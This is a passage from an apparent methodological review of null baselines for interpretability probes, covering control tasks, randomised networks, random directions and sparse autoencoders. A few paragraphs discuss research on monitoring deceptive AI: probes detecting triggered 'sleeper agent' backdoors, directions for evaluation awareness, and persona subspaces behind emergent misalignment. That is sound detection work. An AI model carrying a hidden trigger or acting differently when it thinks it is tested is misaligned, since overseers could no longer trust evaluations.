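Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a problem with this when they replaced the probe with a learned prompt. They trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that made GPT-2 output the tag of a given word. They then did the same with a copy of GPT-2 with randomised weights.

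| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control accuracy, randomised GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 |

Always guessing the most common control tag would score 6.58%. On the trained network, prompting had the highest control accuracy and the lowest selectivity (19.80), which would make it the least trustworthy of the three methods. But on the randomised network, prompting could barely learn anything. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

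Prompting is an unusual case because the prefix changes the network's computation, and a randomised network may be unable to use it. But the two ordinary probes also lost 24 and 13 points when the weights were randomised, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the prompting result. Hewitt and Liang's results also fit the conclusion. With the same kind of probe and the same words, the linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and, by subtraction, 65.2 on the second. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on one set of activations. A difference in selectivity between two layers or networks may only mean that one of them makes words easier to identify.

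### When papers cite control tasks but shuffle labels

Many later papers cite Hewitt and Liang but use a different null model. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict from two countries' names whether they share a border. They built their control tasks "by randomly permuting the target variables". Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models, which they note is what random guessing gives. Their selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 are therefore accuracy minus chance. A probe could do fairly well by memorising that islands have no land neighbours and that some large countries have many. A control task that measured this memorisation would give each country a fixed random property and make each pair's label depend on the two countries' properties.

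*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports selectivity "following" Hewitt and Liang, but it shuffles whole sequences of labels among the inputs. On a task with two equally common answers, the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image generators, permutes labels among examples at the same confidence level and calls this a control task. It explains why held-out performance should stay at chance if arbitrary labels don't generalise. That explanation applies to a probe of any size, so the result doesn't measure the probe's capacity.

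Part of the confusion may come from summaries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends control-task baselines as a standard for probing. It describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", but doesn't mention that every occurrence of a word gets the same label, so a reader who followed that description would shuffle labels.

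Shuffling labels would have hidden the difference between the two ELMo probes. With tags shuffled token by token, the linear probe and the hidden-layer probe would both have scored about as well as guessing the most common tag, which was right 12.58% of the time in Li and colleagues' English data. Subtracting about that much from each probe's real score would give both a "selectivity" of around 85. The control task gave 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe. These papers may still have good evidence for an existence claim, since label shuffling tests that, but they have no evidence ruling out memorisation of recurring items as an explanation for the score.

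Other recent papers keep the structure. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) gave each word a fixed random tag in six languages, and found positive selectivity at every layer of seven models in every language except Igbo. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) assigned random values to whole sequences instead of single words when their probe's target was a statistic of two-word or three-word sequences. In the chain-of-thought study described earlier, Mehrafarin and Konstas assigned random values to positions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* does shuffle its labels, but calls the result a shuffled-label control. It deals with surface text separately, using a classifier given only short sequences of characters from the input.

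A control task should assign random labels to units that recur between training and test data and whose labels a probe could memorise, such as words, positions or countries. If nothing recurs, as when each input is a different news article, giving each input a fixed random label is the same as shuffling the labels. Aduah and Meyer therefore use an untrained network for comparison, rather than a control task, when classifying news topics.

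A control score can also be high for reasons unrelated to memorising. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could recover an object's colour from activations. For one Llama model, probes scored 0.824 on the real task and 0.882 on the control. The paper infers that none of the decoders it tried could recover structure specific to the input. But it counted an answer as correct if it was among the probe's top ten guesses, and there were only about eight colours. A probe can do well on that measure by listing the common colours whatever the object is. The high control score therefore shows that the real score isn't evidence that colour is decodable, but leaves open whether it is. Accuracy on the first guess would be a better test.

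### Why difference-in-means directions need a different control

Even a linear probe can have enough capacity to memorize much of a control task. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task, with about 46,000 weights (1,024 activations × 45 tags) in which to store the mapping. A probe's linearity therefore isn't enough to rule out the concern about capacity, though *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, gives it as one reason the concern doesn't apply to its task.

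A difference-in-means direction has much less room to fit individual examples, because it is just the difference between two averages and no training procedure adjusts it to correct its mistakes. It can still separate the examples used to compute it better than it separates new ones, because each of them contributes to one of the averages. A very common word can also skew an average towards its own activations. Both problems mostly disappear when researchers keep the direction fixed and apply it to new data with different wording, where details specific to the old examples are of little use.

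Barez and colleagues describe such a case. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They computed a direction from the difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", using no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. This direction separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. Memorising can't explain that result, so a control task would add very little.

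The more serious alternative is that many other directions would have worked just as well. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that triggered and ordinary activations lie so far apart that they remain separate when projected onto many directions. In that case, the high AUROC supports using the direction as a detector, but not the specificity claim that the direction is related to danger. To test that claim, a researcher would have to score the same prompts with random directions and with directions from unrelated yes-or-no questions.

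## Did the network compute the information, or was it already in the input?

Shuffled labels and control tasks change the labels but not the network. An untrained-network null keeps the texts, labels, architecture and probe, but replaces some or all of the trained weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network learned in training. If a probe scores as well on the random network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence that the network learned the information. Researchers therefore need this comparison to get from "a probe can read sentiment from the activations" to "the model has learned to represent sentiment".

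### Why a probe can beat chance on an untrained network

A language model first looks up an embedding, which is a vector, for each token. In an untrained model the embeddings are random, but a given token always gets the same one. Suppose we average the embeddings of all the words in a review and train a linear probe on the result. Because the probe is linear, this amounts to giving each word a score and averaging the scores. The 2018 model BERT-base has 768 activations per token, so the probe's weights can give any scores to 768 different words. If "awful" gets a low score and "wonderful" a high one, the probe will separate positive from negative film reviews fairly well, even though the network has learned nothing.

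Later layers don't erase the identity of the words, because each layer of a transformer (the architecture of BERT and most later language models) adds its output to the vector it received. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a more general result for transformers that predict the next token. With randomly drawn weights, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same activations at the last token, and training preserves this. Pimentel and colleagues' point that what matters in trained networks is how easily a probe can extract the information therefore applies to random networks too.

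Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on language modelling, translation and two other tasks. They then trained classifiers with one hidden layer to predict grammatical tags from the activations, using about 50,000 annotated sentences. An untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained network on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags, a set of 1,327 finer categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

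The result changed when the classifiers were trained on only 1% of the annotated sentences. The untrained LSTM fell below every trained network, and below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers were recognising the neighbouring words from the untrained activations and memorising which combinations of words went with which tags. Memorising these takes a lot of labelled data. To check, they trained classifiers to predict the neighbouring words, and the untrained LSTM did better at this than any trained one.

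### Sentiment and parts of speech in randomised BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. It draws 100 random networks, repeats the whole probing analysis on each, and computes a p-value with the formula given earlier.

Their first experiment used 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. At each layer of BERT-base, they averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict sentiment, with ten-fold cross-validation. The probes at every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes trained on the 100 reinitialised networks. A correction for multiple comparisons would not have revealed this, because probes on random networks really do beat chance.

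BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Accuracy measured on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest advantage. The trained network's measured advantage also grew towards the later layers, which suggests that it may be real. But scoring well above 50% is not enough to show that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

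The second experiment used one logistic regression per layer to predict parts of speech in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of annotated news text. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers did significantly better than the random networks, and they beat the random networks by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already linearly readable from the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so what matters is how much the trained network adds.

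### The place coordinates in Llama-2 and Pythia

The same null changes how we should read the results of *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They then predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name, using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. For the largest Llama-2 model, the predictions reached an R² of 0.911 on held-out places, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the mean. They concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and have "basic ingredients of a world model".

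Their other checks addressed different explanations, and none used an untrained network. Nonlinear probes raised R² only to 0.926, which supports the claim that the representation is linear. Putting ten random tokens before each name lowered the scores, so the readout is sensitive to context. They also held out one country at a time, in case the probe had only learned which country each place is in. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. This error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, where chance is 0.5, and they called the result weak evidence that the model represents space itself.

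Gurnee and Tegmark found that R² rose through the first half of the layers, which the embeddings alone can't explain. But they read activations only at the last token of each name, and most names have several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that 97% of the names have more than one token with Pythia's tokenizer. Part of the rise may therefore come from layers moving information from a name's earlier tokens to its last one, which requires no knowledge of geography.

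The third experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* avoids this problem by averaging the activations over all the tokens of a name. It used the same places and Pythia-160m, the smallest model in the original study. For the null, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them 100 times. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the randomised layers. The trained network's final layers exceeded the null by about 25 standard deviations of the null distribution.

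The Z of 25 is large mostly because the random networks differ so little from one another, and the paper describes the improvement as slight. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would easily beat the randomised layers, but its coordinate predictions would be worse than those from the embeddings. Since the paper concludes that the model eventually encodes space beyond the geometry of its embeddings, the appropriate baseline is the embeddings' R² of 0.45, not the randomised layers' 0.38.

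Embeddings can contain coordinates because places in the same region tend to appear in text with similar words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically that if a continuous variable drives which words occur together, a linear probe can decode that variable from the word vectors. The dataset may also contribute, because about a quarter of the names came with a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read it directly, but averaging over all the tokens includes "Iowa" again.

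Barenholtz tested this by replacing the activations with static (context-free) word vectors, rather than by using random networks. Averaged over each place name, these vectors predicted the places' coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. The transformers did better mostly because they put places in the right country. Every representation ordered places poorly within countries. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, predicted coordinates as well as Pythia-2.8B's activations did.

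The existence claim still holds, since a linear probe recovers coordinates from Llama-2 far better than from static word vectors. But an R² of 0.91 is much weaker evidence that the layers build a map than it appears, because the relevant baseline is around 0.5, not zero. It is still uncertain how much Llama-2's own layers add, because neither comparison isolates their contribution. Pythia-160m is over 400 times smaller than the largest Llama-2 model, and the static vectors were trained on different data.

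### Choosing what to randomise

"Untrained network" can refer to several nulls, and the place names show why the choice matters. The R² of 0.45 in Pythia's embeddings comes at least partly from training, because training shaped the embeddings. It counts in favour of the claim that the model learned some geography from text, but not of the claim that its deeper layers compute it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists five ways to build the comparison network:

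| Comparison network | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and token identity | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| Layers random, embeddings kept | Also what training put into the embeddings | Do the trained layers add anything? |
| One layer random | Everything learned in the other layers | Does this layer contribute? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | When did the property become readable? |
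| Trained network with rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual activations? |

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) uses a version of the second null for a task that embeddings can't solve alone. Given a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", a linear readout has to mark the answer. Griffiths and Musolesi froze the layers of four small language models and trained only the readout and the token embeddings, then did the same with random layers. Both conditions have the same trainable parameters and differ only in whether the layers' weights are pretrained or random. The F1 score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers, was 24 to 26 with random layers and 36 to 45 with pretrained ones.

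They also compare this gain with the gain from full training on the task. In the largest model, the scores were 26.1 with random layers, 44.7 with frozen pretrained layers and 65.8 when every weight could change. Pretraining therefore supplied (44.7 − 26.1)/(65.8 − 26.1), or 47%, of full training's improvement over random layers. Using zero as the baseline would have credited pretraining with 68% of the full-training score.

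Randomising one layer is harder to interpret. If we read the activations immediately after that layer, a lower score suggests that the layer contributed something. If we read them several layers later, the score may fall only because the trained layers in between received inputs unlike those they were trained on.

Probing checkpoints from partway through training can show when a property becomes decodable. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trains the same linear probe at successive checkpoints on four datasets, and reports that two kinds of moral distinction become decodable 4,000 training steps apart. An early checkpoint may already have learned which words go with which label, so for its harder moral task the paper also requires the probe to beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

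### Why a random rotation usually changes nothing

A random rotation is a poor null for most linear probes because it leaves their predictions exactly as they were. Let A be the matrix of activations, with one row per example, and let Y be the target values. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives the weights

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

Rotating every activation vector replaces A with AQ, where QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I. The new weights are

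(QᵀAᵀAQ + λI)⁻¹QᵀAᵀY = Qᵀ(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY = QᵀW,

so the new predictions are AQQᵀW = AW, the same as before. Every null run ties with the real result, and p is 1 however good the probe is. The same applies to difference-in-means directions, because the direction rotates along with the activations and the projections don't change.

Rotation does matter if the method treats the axes of individual neurons differently from other directions. For example, some probes penalise the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares. A rotation can turn the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), whose absolute weights sum to 1.4, into (1, 0, 0), whose sum is 1, and this changes the penalty. Scaling each activation separately before fitting can also make the result depend on the rotation. A rotation is therefore a reasonable null for claims about single neurons, such as the "space neurons" that Gurnee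 and Tegmark also report, but not for the claim that a direction encodes latitude.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers also find directions without labels, most often with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The entries in the dictionary are called latents, and many seem to respond to a recognisable concept. To check this automatically, researchers have a language model describe the texts that activate a latent, then test whether a model can use the description to tell which examples activate the latent.

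Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Some copies had entirely random weights and others kept the trained embeddings. In a further control, each occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, which also destroyed token identity. In the largest model, automated descriptions of the autoencoders' features had similar AUROCs for the trained and randomised networks, and AUROCs near chance for the control. In the smallest model, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained one.

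The control suggests that the interpretable latents in random networks depend on token identity. Heap and colleagues found further support for this when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as we would expect if later latents respond to more abstract concepts. In the randomised networks, it tended to stay low, with latents responding to one or a few tokens. The untrained-network null can therefore distinguish trained from randomised networks if the researcher measures a property that token identity alone can't produce.

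They also offer a possible explanation for the high scores. Suppose each embedding is Dz, where D is a matrix of directions and z has only a few large entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same sparse z but different directions, so a sparse autoencoder can still find z. Their toy experiments suggest that random layers may even increase sparsity, and they leave open whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the input.

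The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title, which is about the metrics, fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that sparse autoencoders find no more in trained networks than in random ones.

A follow-up paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), keeps the trained language model and randomises parts of the autoencoder. This tests whether the autoencoder had to learn its directions, not whether the language model computed anything. In one version, each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing facts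 (0.73 against 0.72).

But a cosine limit of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. At one setting, a single latent still predicted a concept as well as in a fully trained autoencoder, with a score of 0.70 for both. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

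### Random networks are good feature extractors

The main objection to the untrained-network null is that a random network's activations also carry information about the input. Engineers have long exploited this in reservoir computing, where they fix a random recurrent network and train only a readout on top of it for tasks such as speech recognition and time-series prediction. Zhang and Bowman cite reservoir computing as a precedent for their untrained baseline. A random network mixes its inputs in many different ways, and with enough labelled data a readout can usually find a useful mixture. A readout from a trained network may therefore do no better than one from a random network, even though the information is present in both.

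Failing to outperform a random network shouldn't be treated as evidence that a direction is absent. If a sentiment direction classifies 80% of new reviews correctly and a random network would do equally well, the direction still exists and may be perfectly good for monitoring, but the researcher can't attribute its accuracy to training.

Equal scores also don't mean that the two networks make the property available in the same way. The probe on the random network may be memorising words, while the trained network may have placed similar words close together. Training the probe on less data can reveal this difference, as it did for Zhang and Bowman. Testing the probe on words that never occurred in its training data can also reveal it. A fully random embedding contains no information about the meaning of a new word, so the probe has to rely on familiar words around it. A trained embedding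 may place a new word like "dreadful" close enough to a familiar one like "awful" for the probe to get it right.

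## What does a random vector rule out, and how should it be drawn?

A random-vector null keeps the network, the texts and the labels, and replaces only the claimed direction. It tests whether an arbitrary direction would have given the same result, so researchers use it to support claims of specificity. It needs no retraining and only a few lines of code, which is probably why it is popular. But most papers draw isotropic random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these are almost perpendicular to the claimed direction and usually pick up very little of the activations' variance, so they are easy to beat.

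### Random directions are almost perpendicular to everything

We draw an isotropic direction v in d dimensions by sampling d independent standard normal numbers and dividing the resulting vector by its length. All orientations are equally likely, so the cosine between v and any fixed unit vector u has the same distribution as the first coordinate of v. That distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same mean, so that mean is 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

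Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 activations per token, so the cosine between a random direction and the claimed direction has a standard deviation of 0.014. About 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.027 and 0.027, and fewer than one in a trillion have a cosine beyond ±0.1. A thousand random vectors would therefore include none at, say, 60 degrees to the claimed direction, so their failure can't support a claim that the direction is unique.

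The same arithmetic largely determines the outcome of many ablation controls. Ablating v removes a share (v·u)² of the squared length of any vector along u, and for a random v this share averages 1/d. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ablated difference-in-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. This reduced the separation between the classes by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions, and the median ratio of the two reductions was 2,552. Henry warns against reading that ratio as an effect size, because it roughly doubles when a model's width doubles.

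Henry relies instead on the concept direction beating all ten random directions in each of 472 combinations of concept and model. This refutes the idea that removing any direction at all would destroy the separation. But Henry had already excluded the 21 combinations in which ablating the concept direction failed to reduce separation. Almost any reduction beats 0.07%, so this result was close to guaranteed.

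Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similarly large ratio in Qwen2.5-14B. For each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a cautious one. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.513, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). This is 657 times the overlap expected between random subspaces, which is 4/5,120, or 0.00078. However, subspaces for a contrast in writing style overlapped by 0.801, over 1,000 times the random value. An overlap far above the random value therefore couldn't show that persona was unusual, and Nadaf then compares persona with style directly.

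### How much variance a random direction picks up

The projection variance of a direction is the variance of the activations' projections onto it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the projection variance of v is vᵀΣv. We can write this in terms of the principal components, which are perpendicular axes e₁, …, e_d with variances λ₁, …, λ_d:

vᵀΣv = λ₁(v·e₁)² + … + λ_d(v·e_d)².

For an isotropic direction, each squared cosine averages 1/d, so the projection variance averages (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d, which equals tr(Σ)/d.

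This comparison is fair only if activations vary about equally along every dimension, and they usually don't. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that a single dimension accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest share in OLMo-3-7B is 1.4%. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so its dominant one has over 2,000 times the average variance.

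### Why random probes score 0.5

Reversing a direction v reverses the order of all the scores, so −v misranks every pair of examples that v ranks correctly. Leaving ties aside, the AUROC of −v is therefore 1 minus the AUROC of v. An isotropic draw is as likely to produce −v as v, so the average AUROC of random directions is exactly 0.5 for any network, layer and pair of classes, even if almost every direction separates the classes perfectly. In that case, half the random directions would have an AUROC close to 1 and the other half close to 0.

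The average therefore carries no information, but the spread around 0.5 does. To see how large the spread should be, suppose the means of two classes are 10 apart, the total variance within each class is tr(Σ) = 10,000, and the standard deviation along the line joining the means is 2. If the scores within each class are normally distributed with equal spread, then

AUROC = Φ(gap between the means / (√2 × standard deviation)),

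where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Along the mean difference this is Φ(10/2.83), or 0.9998.

With 5,120 dimensions, a typical random direction has a cosine of 0.014 with the mean difference, so the gap shrinks to 0.14. The standard deviation along it is about √(10,000/5,120), or 1.4. The AUROC is Φ(0.14/1.98), which is 0.53, or 0.47 if the direction points the other way. The number of dimensions, d, doesn't affect the AUROC, because the ratio of the gap (10/√d) to the standard deviation (100/√d) is always 0.1.

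This calculation doesn't depend on what distinguishes the classes, so the result would still be 0.9998 against 0.53 whether they differed in sentiment, length or punctuation. For a typical random direction to reach 0.7, the class means would have to be about 74 apart instead of 10.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no direction has a higher AUROC than the one from linear discriminant analysis. This method multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which gives less weight to axes along which each class spreads widely. The mean difference alone isn't the best direction in this setting because it lacks this adjustment, as does a random direction.

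### The random probes in the evaluation-awareness study

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, published in August 2026, draws a stronger conclusion from random probes than they can support. Its direction is the average difference in activations between 16 pairs of prompts, one referring to a real user and the other to an evaluator. The researchers used it to separate 100 questions from MASK, a test of honesty, from 100 real conversations in the WildChat collection. They then repeated the test with isotropic random directions from ten seeds and got the AUROCs near 0.5 mentioned earlier, with narrow bands around them. According to the paper, this confirms that the separation is "specific to evaluation awareness" rather than a generic property of the activations.

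The narrow bands rule out the possibility that the MASK and WildChat prompts lie so far apart that many directions separate them, as MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected of their sleeper-agent prompts. If they did, the random AUROCs would have scattered widely on both sides of 0.5. The control also rules out some errors in the code, such as a scoring script that returns 0.7 for any direction.

The random directions would have scored about the same even if the learned direction had tracked topic or length. The paper lists differences in topic, style and length between the two test sets among its limitations, and responds that the 16 pairs hold style and content fixed. The matched pairs are a better argument than the random probes because they make it unlikely that the direction was built from such features. They don't show what the direction detects in the test sets, where a modest overlap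 with a direction for length could produce an AUROC of 0.7. One check would be to build directions from other matched contrasts, such as formal and casual requests, and score the same test prompts with them.

Other results in the paper also weaken the interpretation. In the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below chance at several layers. For Nemotron3-49B, averaging the scores over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onward. The paper interprets this as a real separation whose sign depends on the benchmark. But a direction that tracked evaluation should put test questions on the same side for every benchmark.

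Random directions were more informative when the researchers used a statistic that ignores sign. They had a language model rate how openly each response mentioned being tested, and correlated these ratings with the projections. They then compared the learned directions' largest absolute correlation across layers with the largest from random directions. In four of six models, the learned directions had the lower maximum. The largest correlation for a learned direction in any model was 0.188, against 0.134 for random directions in the same model. Because random directions could have produced large values here, the comparison was a real test, and it supports the paper's conclusion that the projections barely predict what the models write.

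### Drawing directions that resemble real ones

The main argument for a stronger null is that an isotropic direction is a poor model of a difference-in-means direction fitted to noise. If the two classes don't differ, the difference between their sample means is entirely sampling error. With n₁ and n₂ independent examples, that error has covariance Σ(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where Σ is the covariance of the activations, so it points mostly along the axes where the activations vary most.

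The error can also be longer than the true difference. In the worked example, with 100 examples per class, its expected squared length is 10,000 × 2/100 = 200, so its length is about 14, compared with 10 for the true difference.

A covariance-matched random direction reproduces this tendency. We draw a vector from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ, then scale it to length 1. The table compares it with other ways of drawing a direction:

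| Draw | How to make it | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Normal vector with equal variance along every axis | Length only |
| Within the top principal components | Random combination of the k axes with the most variance | The dominant subspace, but not the differences in variance within it |
| Covariance-matched | Normal vector with covariance Σ | How strongly directions favour each axis, on average |
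| Real difference | One real activation vector minus another | The same, plus any structure that a normal distribution leaves out |
| Variance-matched | Any of the above, keeping only draws with the same projection variance as the claimed direction | How much variance the direction picks up |

*SteerCheck* uses k = 8 for the draws within the top principal components. With so few dimensions, random directions are no longer nearly perpendicular, and two of them typically have a cosine of about 1/√8, or 0.35. If the claimed direction lies in this subspace, many of the null directions will partly align with it, so a real effect may not stand out from theirs.

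The participation ratio, (λ₁ + … + λ_d)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²), roughly indicates how much stricter covariance matching is than isotropic sampling. It equals d when all the variances are equal and approaches 1 when one axis dominates. On average, a covariance-matched direction captures a share of the total variance close to 1 divided by this ratio. Reblitz-Richardson measured a participation ratio of 43 in OLMo-3-7B, so a covariance-matched direction there captures about 2.3% of the variance, compared with 1/4,096, or 0.02%, for an isotropic direction.

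This null overturned a finding in one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments. Reblitz-Richardson started the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with increasingly strong arguments for complying with a request. The activations moved steadily along a refusal direction towards compliance, which seemed to confirm a change in the model's answers. But the movement was as large along about one in five covariance-matched directions, so Reblitz-Richardson no longer treats it as specific to refusal. Isotropic directions would probably have shown much less movement, and the effect would still have looked specific to refusal.

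However, covariance matching isn't stricter for every measurement. In the worked example, the axis joining the class means has a variance of only 4 out of 10,000, so covariance-matched draws seldom have a large component along it. With a participation ratio of 43, a typical draw would have an AUROC of 0.504, even closer to chance than the 0.53 for an isotropic draw. The covariance-matched null is stricter when the classes differ along a high-variance axis, as they may well do if their prompts differ in length or format.

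### When one activation dominates

Covariance matching breaks down in models where one or a few activations have most of the variance, because nearly all the draws then point the same way. Reblitz-Richardson found that the 95th percentile of the absolute cosine between such random directions was 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B, but 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the Qwen model, even a thousand draws are little more than copies of one direction, so their overlap with any other direction or subspace depends mostly on whether that direction or subspace includes the dominant axis.

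Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each activation by its standard deviation before computing both the real directions and the null. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in the Qwen model and from 1.5 to 89 in the Llama model. An alternative is to project out every activation that accounts for more than 5% of the variance.

The two remedies can lead to opposite conclusions. One test measured how much of a refusal direction lies in a subspace for moral content. After standardising, the figure was 0.20 for refusal and 0.10 for the controls, but after projecting out the large activations, it was 0.21 for refusal and 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that changing the null cannot fix a measurement in such a space, and that the researcher has to change the prompt format or the token position. Plotting the cosines between null draws before running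 the test would take almost no effort and would reveal the problem.

### Matching the projection variance

A variance-matched random direction addresses the narrower objection that ablating the claimed direction had an effect only because it removed more of the activations. To construct one, a researcher can draw many covariance-matched candidates and keep those whose projection variance is within, say, 10% of the claimed direction's. If too few qualify, blending isotropic and covariance-matched draws gives a wider range of variances.

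*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) is a case where this would have helped. Zhao fitted a direction to 636 sentences, each scored on a scale from −5 (despair) to +5 (peace and compassion). In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the direction lowered the R² of a refitted probe from 0.781 to 0.273. Ablating a direction fitted to permuted scores left R² at 0.776.

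The real direction accounted for 4.82% of the total variance, about 100 times the isotropic average in that model, and the permuted directions accounted for substantially less. The fall in R² is so large that much of it would probably remain in a comparison matched for variance, but the existing controls can't separate the effect of removing this particular direction from the effect of removing so much variance.

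The same objection applies to controls that remove whole subspaces. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations while fine-tuning a model on bad advice, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension changed nothing. But a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average only k/d of the variance, or 0.16% for eight dimensions out of 5,120, so a control with the same number of dimensions can remove much less variance. Researchers can also match controls by how much they disrupt the model's output, which is often closer to what matters in steering experiments.

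### The errors of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activation vectors imperfectly, and in 2024 Wes Gurnee used an isotropic null to test how much the error matters. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions and, for comparison, moved the original activations the same distance in isotropic random directions. Gurnee then measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after each change, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ more. The reconstructions changed the predictions about 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did. This puzzled interpretability researchers, and Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in unusually harmful directions.

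This null matched only the size of the error. Gurnee pointed out at the time that real activations aren't isotropic. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether this explained the result.

Lee and Heimersheim first had to correct an earlier baseline, which Heimersheim had helped design. That baseline drew a synthetic activation vector with the mean and covariance of real ones, and moved the original activation towards it. The direction of movement was x_synthetic − x_original, so each step also removed some of the original activation. This removal was disruptive in itself, which made the comparison unfair to directions that don't involve the original. They replaced that direction with the difference between two synthetic vectors, x₁ − x₂, and also tried the difference between two real activation vectors from other places in the text.

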